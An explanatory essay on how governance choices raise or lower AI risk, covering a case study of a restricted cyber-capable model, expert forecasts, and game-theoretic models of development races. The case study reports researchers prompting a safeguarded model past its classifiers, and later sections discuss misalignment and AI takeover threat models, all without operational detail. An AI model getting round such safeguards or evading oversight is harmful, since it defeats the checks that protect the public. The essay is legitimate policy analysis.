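# How governance choices could raise or lower the risk from AI

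## What does it mean to say that governance determines AI risk?

AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and institutions through which people make and carry out decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes statutes and treaties, as well as a company's policy on who may use its newest system and researchers' unwritten customs about what to publish. Advanced AI could do serious harm, for instance by helping criminals break into computer networks or by pursuing goals that its developers never intended. Discussions of that danger often begin with how capable the technology will become and how hard it will be to control. The claim that governance determines risk means that the danger also depends on how people govern AI. The same AI system may be fairly safe under one set of rules and dangerous under another, and a badly chosen rule may leave people less safe than no rule at all. "Determines"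 is a little strong, since capability and technical safety matter as well.

### Governance, institutions, norms and risk

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two senses of "governance" in *AI Governance*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The descriptive sense covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. The normative sense is the aspiration that these should lead to good decisions. A claim about risk needs the descriptive sense, which includes reckless company policies and clumsy laws. If only good decisions counted as governance, governance could never raise the risk.

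The same chapter defines an institution as any social structure that shapes behaviour, which includes rituals as well as regulators. A norm is an informal institution, a shared expectation about how to behave that people may follow even when no law requires it. For example, security researchers generally tell a program's makers about a flaw before telling the public, largely because their colleagues expect it.

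Risk is the probability that a specified harm occurs within a specified period. Conditional risk is that probability given a certain set of rules or practices.

Dafoe's earlier essay, also titled *AI Governance* (2020), gives a reason to count governance, usually thought of as a remedy, among the causes of harm. People tend to look for the cause of a disaster close to the event, in a malicious user or a careless engineer. Dafoe adds structural risks, which arise from how incentives and institutions fit together. For example, the combustion engine brought urban sprawl and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one person's negligence or malice. Such background causes can matter as much as the immediate ones. Dafoe draws a comparison with cancer, where policies against smoking can do more than further investment in chemotherapy.

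### Risk as a conditional quantity

For example, on 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix their flaws before other people obtained a similar model. Anthropic could instead have sold Mythos Preview to anyone from the first day.

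Both scenarios involve the same model, with the same skill at breaking software. They differ in who holds it, what they may ask of it, and how much repair work defenders finish before attackers get the same help. Each of these affects the chance of a damaging attack, so the probability of harm depends on the rules even when capability stays fixed. Anyone who quotes a single figure for "the risk from AI" is therefore also forecasting, perhaps without noticing, which rules people will adopt.

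The forecast can be written out. Let *H* be the harm, and let *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on be the possible sets of rules, defined so that exactly one of them will hold. Then

$$P(H) = \sum_i P(G_i)\,P(H \mid G_i)$$

To calculate the overall risk, we multiply the probability of each possible set of rules by the risk under it, then add up the results. In this example, *H* is a major cyberattack carried out with the model's help within a year, and all the numbers are invented.

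| Rules | Probability of these rules | Risk under them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for defenders only | 0.7 | 2% | 1.4% |
| Immediate general release | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 4.4% |

A campaign or law that raises the probability of restricted access from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the total risk to 2.8%. Safeguards that halve the risk under general release would instead lower it to 2.9%. In this example, making restricted access more likely and making general release safer reduce the total risk by about the same amount.

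Restricting access can also raise the total risk. Suppose that restriction leaves most defenders without the tool, while thieves steal a copy, so that the risk under restricted access is 12%. Then the total rises as restriction becomes more likely. Whether strict rules lower the risk depends entirely on the conditional risks, which somebody has to estimate.

The risk "given" strict rules can mislead, because strict rules often follow a frightening incident and so may appear alongside high danger even where they help. For a decision, the relevant risk is the one we would face if people were to put the rules in place, with everything else as it is.

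There is also reason to doubt any figures put into the formula, including the experts' own estimates. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that probabilities of unprecedented AI disasters are personal judgements collected by polling experts, and that calculating with them makes them look more precise than they are. This is less of a problem for the formula's structure, which is useful mainly because it shows where the thesis could fail. Governance makes no difference to risk if the conditional risks are all equal, and it offers no way to lower risk if only one set of rules ever had a real chance.

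Rules can move a conditional risk by three routes.

- **What gets built.** A law, a treaty or a company's own policy can stop or delay the training of a system. This route played little part in the Mythos decision, because Anthropic had already trained the model.
- **How carefully developers build and release it.** Testing, security and staged access belong here. The April restriction worked mainly by this route.
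- **How people use it and withstand its misuse.** Rules can forbid a use, require monitoring, or get flaws repaired before anyone attacks them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's name for the April programme, depended on partners doing that repair work.

### How much difference the restriction made

If Mythos Preview had been no better than the models already on sale, holding it back would have changed nothing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June. Epoch AI separates two skills that an attacker needs: discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit, a working method of attack that takes advantage of it.

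The jump in exploit development was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also describes a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

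The gain in discovery is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. It is unclear how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In the code of curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch AI, the model's advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are severe.

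Releasing the model immediately would probably have carried more risk than restricting it, though nobody has measured how much more. A jump in exploit development helps attackers more directly than a jump in finding vulnerabilities does, and Epoch AI expects that wide availability of such skills would force defenders to patch much faster or face many more successful attacks. If the model had been a breakthrough only in finding vulnerabilities, there might have been a good case for immediate release, since many defenders can search their own code in parallel. Restriction could reduce the risk only temporarily, because a developer following the trend would reach the same level about seven months later.

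It is doubtful that defenders used the time well, since finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier observed that almost none of the flaws had been patched, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them, and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check. Anthropic did publish a ledger of its disclosures, but according to Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security firm VulnCheck, the ledger was not updated again until the project was almost five months old.

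On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that it had taken under three months to go from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to a public version.

The launch is unusually good evidence for the conditional view because the two products are the same underlying model under different rules. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the company's tests, which included no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outsiders did try to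 evade the safeguards. A public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its own tests then indicated that weaker models on the market could identify the same flaws, and it concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class systems. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more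 false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. Even if the account is accurate, the June release does not show what an unrestricted release in April would have done, because Fable 5 had classifiers and defenders had already had two months with Mythos Preview. The April release never happened, so its effects cannot be observed, and the same is usually true of the alternatives to other decisions of this kind.

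### Whether there is a choice

The thesis can also fail if only one set of rules ever had a real chance, and Dafoe's reading of history comes close to that. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argues that a new technology doesn't itself force anyone to adopt it, but military and economic competition pushes societies to do so, because those that adopt a powerful capability tend to overwhelm or outgrow those that decline it. Japan had deliberately limited its technological development for centuries when Commodore Perry's steam-powered American warships sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. It could not resist them and had to open itself to trade. Within 15 years it had gone through the Meiji Restoration and was rushing to catch up.

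Dafoe argues that history is more than the sum of what people try to do, because a push in one direction may set off an equal push back. He sees something similar in AI research. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If no one had found them by the time computing was cheap, almost any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. If that is right, a rule that stops one laboratory mostly changes who makes a discovery first.

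Dafoe's handbook chapter extends the point to states. The US Department of Defense long prioritized keeping a human in the loop for its weapons, but even supporters of the policy concede that it cannot hold where the response must be instant. Dafoe also expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is more widespread, harder to separate from valuable civilian uses and harder to verify. A race can also push developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. On this account, the rules will probably be permissive, regardless of what anyone would prefer.

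Critics reply that the belief in inevitability is partly self-fulfilling. Loi and colleagues argue that once people assume artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities) is coming, that assumption constrains every other policy, when AGI ought to be one outcome among others that a society may promote or avoid. People then debate how to align such a system and stop asking whether to build it. In the formula, the probability of each set of rules depends partly on what people think is possible. Officials who are convinced that restraint is hopeless will not attempt it, which makes it less likely.

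In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found determinism in three manifesto-style texts: one by a group that warns of human extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen in praise of acceleration, and one by a research institute concerned with present-day injustice. Each text describes a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this crowds out more modest and adaptable policies.

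Dafoe argues that a naive picture of what is possible hinders people who want to shape history, and that they should put their effort where the structure will not cancel it. This is fair advice, but it assumes they can tell in advance where those places are. The newsletter criticalmaas uses cases of surprising technological divergence in premodern societies to argue that more paths were open than one would naively assume, but acknowledges that their relevance to the modern era can be challenged.

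Both sides concede a good deal. Dafoe accepts that his determinism is not absolute: people have some say over how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. He credits a norm, the nuclear taboo, with holding back the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, and he thinks treaties and institutions can change the rules of a race so that the racers bear the risks they create. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks from powerful AI are real. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they cannot say how such stories reach policymakers. They base their account of policy narrowing on documents and have not traced it through actual decisions.

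People still disagree about how much competition limits governance choices, and the answer probably differs from rule to rule. Anthropic wrote in April that it would not be long before Mythos-level skills spread, but it still chose who would have them first, and it kept to that choice for nine weeks with GPT-5.5 not far behind. The US government took a leading commercial model off the market within three days of its launch, then let it return in under three weeks.

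## How much do experts think governance changes the risk?

Most published forecasts of AI disaster give a single probability. For example, the mean forecast of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting website Metaculus was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to the current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). A single probability can't show how much the rules matter. Estimating that requires asking for the same probability under at least two sets of rules, which a few researchers have now done.

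### Current practice compared with "pragmatic" effort

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how much governance changes 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

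For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage that is hard to quantify, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no further AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The table gives the average estimates for five of the risks. The relative falls are calculated from the rounded figures.

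| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to do mass harm, for instance by deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Eighteen of the 24 risks exceeded 10% under business as usual. Five still exceeded 10% with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%.

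So these experts think fairly ordinary effort would remove roughly half of the risk of catastrophe but leave a good deal of it. Expected severity also fell for all 24 risks. It is much less clear what the experts thought would cause the drop. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on numbers that meant little to them. One expert may therefore have imagined better security at a few companies while another imagined a treaty. They also did not ask which measures would work, and some experts may have imagined technical fixes that developers would have adopted anyway.

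The largest risks fell furthest in percentage points. They may be the easiest to reduce, or they may just have had more room to fall, since a risk of 21% can drop further than one of 11%. The same pattern would have appeared if every expert had cut every estimate by the same proportion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations. The relative falls in the table vary less than people might expect, although competitive dynamics stands out.

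The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and nobody has checked them against how often such events happen. The panel members know about AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and some volunteered, which probably attracted people who were already worried. In earlier forecasting tournaments, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters did. If the panel overstated both scenarios by the same factor, the relative fall would still be correct, but the fall in percentage points would be too large. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe, though the loss is far more likely. We can't add the risks together to get a total because they overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

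A bigger gap in the study is that it didn't estimate how much bad governance could raise the risk. Business as usual already includes the laws and company policies of late 2025, so the study compares existing governance with somewhat better governance. No scenario described worse governance, such as a law that drives development into secrecy or a government that repeals its safety rules. One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", to which the panel gave about a 14% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. But the study defined this as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, which includes rules that are too weak or too late but not rules that do harm.

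The experts were not confident that anyone would make the effort, either. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Saeri and colleagues point out that efforts by both groups could weaken together, because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker regulation.

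### Forecasts for particular policies

Forecasts are more useful for choosing a policy when they estimate the risk under that policy. The best recent example is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, and again with safeguards in place.

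In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers of frontier models had to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

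On these numbers, the two safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk and nearly all of the increase due to AI. That is a larger relative fall than for any of the five Delphi risks above, and here we know roughly what caused it. It does not show that the safeguards would stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, because screening DNA orders would also hinder attackers who never use AI, so part of the fall may come from the original 0.3%. The 0.4% estimate covers both measures together, so a government cannot use it to decide which one to adopt first.

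The same experts badly misjudged the speed of AI progress. Most expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of these was matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which OpenAI's model o3 had already done by April 2025. This error weakens the experts' conditional forecasts less than their timing forecasts. The median expert had said that the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on that test. Anyone who trusted that estimate could raise their own from 0.3% to 1.5% after o3's result, without polling the experts again.

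New evidence may also narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial, run by the organisation Active Site, of whether access to language models helped novices do laboratory work. After respondents learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. It is hard to know how much the results contributed, since people often move towards a group's opinion when they see it.

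Forecasts of how likely humans are to lose control of AI under different policies come mostly from individuals. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" in which the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

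On these numbers, the plan makes a great difference if governments adopt it, but advocating for it makes a smaller one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan. Raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 20% would then lower the total risk from about 48% to 43%. That is still a huge benefit if the catastrophe is human extinction, but much less than the drop from 50% without the plan to 15% with it.

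*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a wider range. It sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. He still recommends working mainly on the middle cases, because the safest future is a poor target if it is very unlikely. In one middle case, an AI company uses a lead of a few months for safety work. In another, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

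Kokotajlo's 15% and Greenblatt's 7% both describe a decade of international restraint, but they measure different harms, and each is one person's judgement. Each probability also applies to a whole future, including the politics that led to it. A world with the will for a ten-year slowdown would probably be more careful in other ways, so we can't credit the entire difference to the agreement. Greenblatt's worst scenario is one of neglect, so his estimates, like the Delphi panel's, leave out the case in which people try hard and make things worse.

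### A decision not to build, as one barrier among four

Another approach is to break the risk into parts and see how much a governance choice could change the total. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive AI:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity collectively bans the research that would lead to it.
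- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- **Oversight.** Powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as well as literal extinction, and the period is a few thousand years. If *F*₁ to *F*₄ are the failures of the four barriers, in order, then

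$$P(\text{destruction}) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1,F_2)\,P(F_4 \mid F_1,F_2,F_3)$$

A pessimist who gives each of the four barriers a 90% chance of failing gets a total risk of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If a political movement raised the chance of a ban to 50%, the second barrier's chance of failing would fall to 50% and the total risk to about 36%. Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one barrier's chance of failing halves the total risk, however weak the other three are.

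Governance also affects oversight and alignment, because laws can require monitoring and a slower race can leave more time for alignment research. If better rules lowered the failure rates of the ban, alignment and oversight from 0.9 to 0.7 each, the total risk would be about 31%, slightly lower than if only the ban's failure rate fell to 0.5.

These figures are illustrative, and small disagreements about them compound. Someone who gives each barrier a 90% chance of success gets a risk of one in ten thousand, 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%, but they base this on argument and did not poll anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components of its own and reports that no one seems to have collected expert estimates of those either.

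Multiplying the numbers is valid even if the barriers depend on one another, provided that each number is the chance of failure given that the earlier barriers have already failed, which is hard to estimate. Judging each barrier separately and then multiplying assumes that the barriers are independent. They may well not be, because a fierce race could defeat a ban, rush alignment and weaken oversight all at once. If four barriers each have a 90% chance of failing when judged separately, the chance that all four fail could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If the ban's chance of failing is 50% instead, the range is 20% to 50%, and the 36% is only one point in it. The ban lowers the risk whether or not the barriers are independent.

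The drop from 66% to 36% also depends on changing one barrier without affecting the others. But Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban, so safety work that prevents accidents may make a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology saves a small city from an AI system in 2030, nobody feels the need to stop AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better oversight in the 36% case fails 70% of the time instead of 90%, but having fewer accidents raises the ban's failure rate from 50% to 70%. The total risk then rises to about 40%. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that we should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular one averts direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use accidents and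 near misses as occasions for a ban.

A 50% chance of a ban may be an overestimate. Accidents have sometimes turned people against a technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and no one has banned them. A ban on powerful AI would also have to last for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if every government and company agreed that the technology was too dangerous, they might still fail to stop, because whoever builds it first stands to gain enormously while everyone shares the risk.

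## Why does competition lead developers to take more risk than they want?

Cappelen and colleagues describe a race, a competition in which a developer gains by being first and can move faster by doing less safety work. Both conditions are necessary, because nobody would need to hurry if being first brought no advantage, and the fastest developer could also be the safest if safety work took no time or money. When both hold, developers can end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Little data exists on how this happens in AI development, so most of the argument rests on mathematical models.

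### Capability, safety and hostility

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that compete to build the first true AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to decide the outcome for everyone. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and *µ*.
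- *µ* is the largest possible gap in capability. If it is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, cutting corners does.
- Safety is each team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

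Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of building a safe AI first. If only one of them lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of building AI first rises to 59.5%, and its chance of doing so without a disaster rises to about 54%. Both teams therefore have an incentive to take fewer precautions.

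The cutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. The same cut makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

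$$\text{safety} = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. In the example, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its chance of building a safe AI first has fallen from 50% to 25%. Both would be better off if both were careful, yet neither can gain by being careful alone.

The next table gives the probability of disaster, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* = 2. At this value, a team can make up half of the largest possible gap in capability by taking no precautions.

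| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams never raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. For example, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

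### Why more information can raise the danger

In each row of the table, the risk rises or stays the same as the teams learn more, although people usually expect openness to make a race safer.

When the two teams with *e* = 1 know nothing about capabilities, each expects to win half the time, and a small cut in safety adds too little to its chances to be worth the danger. A weak team that knows its own capability knows that it will probably lose. Precautions only matter to it in the few cases where it wins, so it gives up most of them. A team with a capability of 0.5 out of a possible 2 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. Usually a stronger and more careful team beats it, but if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken few precautions.

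When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader chooses less safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe, but in this example the lead is smaller than that three times out of four.

When enmity is below 1 and skill matters little, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also defend the seemingly odd case in which teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013, research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare their released models on public benchmarks, so they are probably closer to the last column, where teams know everyone's capability.

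The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of *µ* or *e*. Another limitation of the model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival cutting corners, or slow down on condition that the others do too.

### When a safety rule helps

Regulation is not always needed in a race, even in theory. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because players copy whoever is earning more. Its simulation has 100 virtual teams that race in pairs for a large prize. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's previous move. A team that cuts corners moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic model, the disaster harms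 nobody else.

If the prize is near and far larger than any income along the way, two comparisons matter. The first is what would be best for the teams as a group. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams share it too, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so they earn *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time. Care is better for the group when that number is below 1, which means

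$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

The other comparison is what teams will actually do, given that a careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind. A careful team gets half a prize from one meeting and nothing from the other. A careless team gets a whole prize from one and half a prize from the other, both multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Careful habits spread only if ½ is greater than 3/2 × *s*(1 − *p*), which means

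$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are about 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster | Best for the teams as a group | What teams do without a rule | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cut corners | Costs more than it saves |
| 33% to 78% | Taking care | Cut corners | Helps |
| Above 78% | Taking care | Take care | Unnecessary |

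Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. With five teams in each race, the lower boundary stays at 33%, but the upper boundary rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins.

If the prize is far away, however, and teams live mainly on their current income, careful habits spread by themselves. For some fairly low risks, teams are then more careful than is good for them as a group, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in those cases. A regulator would therefore have to know how close the prize is as well as how dangerous the technology is. Han (2023) acknowledges in a later overview, *Evolutionary game theory*, that the data needed to estimate the danger and the gain in speed usually don't exist early in a technology's development.

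### When the public bears the harm

The 33% boundary is questionable because it implies that a rule against a 30% chance of disaster would be over-regulation, holding back useful innovation for too little benefit. That may be reasonable for a start-up risking its own money, but not for a system that could kill people who have no stake in the company.

Han and colleagues also test a version in which a disaster costs the careful rival some or all of its earnings. In a short race, this moves neither boundary, because a careful team that has lost to a careless one has already missed the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. This version still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

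Harm to the public is easy to add. Suppose that each disaster costs outsiders *h* times what it costs the careless developer. Care is then better for society when

$$p > \frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + h}$$

With *s* = 1.5 and *h* = 9, the lower boundary falls from 33% to 3.3%. The upper boundary stays at 78% because the developers do not bear the extra harm and so behave as before. A rule now helps between 3.3% and 78%, a range that includes most of the zone where a rule was inadvisable in the original model. If *h* is 99, the lower boundary falls to about 0.3%.

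The public can also gain from faster innovation, which has the opposite effect. If outsiders gained nine times as much as the developer from a success and lost nine times as much from a disaster, the lower boundary would be about 18%. Over-regulation is therefore still possible, particularly for technologies with large public benefits and limited accidents. For AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, *h* is probably so large that the innovation zone hardly exists.

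### Punishment, reward and voluntary agreements

Even where a rule would help, how people enforce it matters. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful teams that can slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one, though doing either somewhat slows their own work. In practice, a company might report a careless rival's misconduct or refuse to work with that rival, and it might reward a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff.

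Punishment works well in the dilemma zone. It can reduce unsafe behaviour even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender, and the strongest punishments, which stop both teams altogether, make careful behaviour win throughout the zone. But when punishment slows the punisher little and the offender a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone, where the teams would be better off without it. Rewards avoid this problem but are usually weaker, and they beat punishment only if they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be better when it is clearly high. This advice depends on the same assumption about who is harmed. If the public bears the harm, being too lenient by mistake can do far more damage than being too strict.

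Voluntary agreements are meant to provide the benefits of punishment even when the level of risk is unknown. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams can first promise each other to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both sign. A team that signs and then cheats faces a penalty, but a team that refuses to sign can cut corners without one.

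The results are good in all three zones. When the risk is low, teams that refuse to sign take over, and innovation continues. When the risk is very high, teams are careful with or without an agreement. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams sign, keep the agreement, punish partners who cheat, and cut corners when competing with teams that won't sign. Refusing to sign therefore brings no advantage in speed. The results are similar whether the other team or an outside institution imposes the penalty, but some teams sign and cheat if penalties are weak or burdensome to impose.

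This is a clever solution to the regulator's lack of information, but it works only because the teams themselves know when taking risks benefits them. What benefits them also benefits society only if nobody else gets hurt. With *h* = 9, a team facing a 20% chance of disaster would still refuse to sign, and the agreement would leave it free to endanger the public. Teams also stay in the agreement because others threaten to be reckless in return if they don't. Han and colleagues make a good case for adding binding agreements between companies to rules that protect outsiders, but a weak one for relying on such agreements alone.

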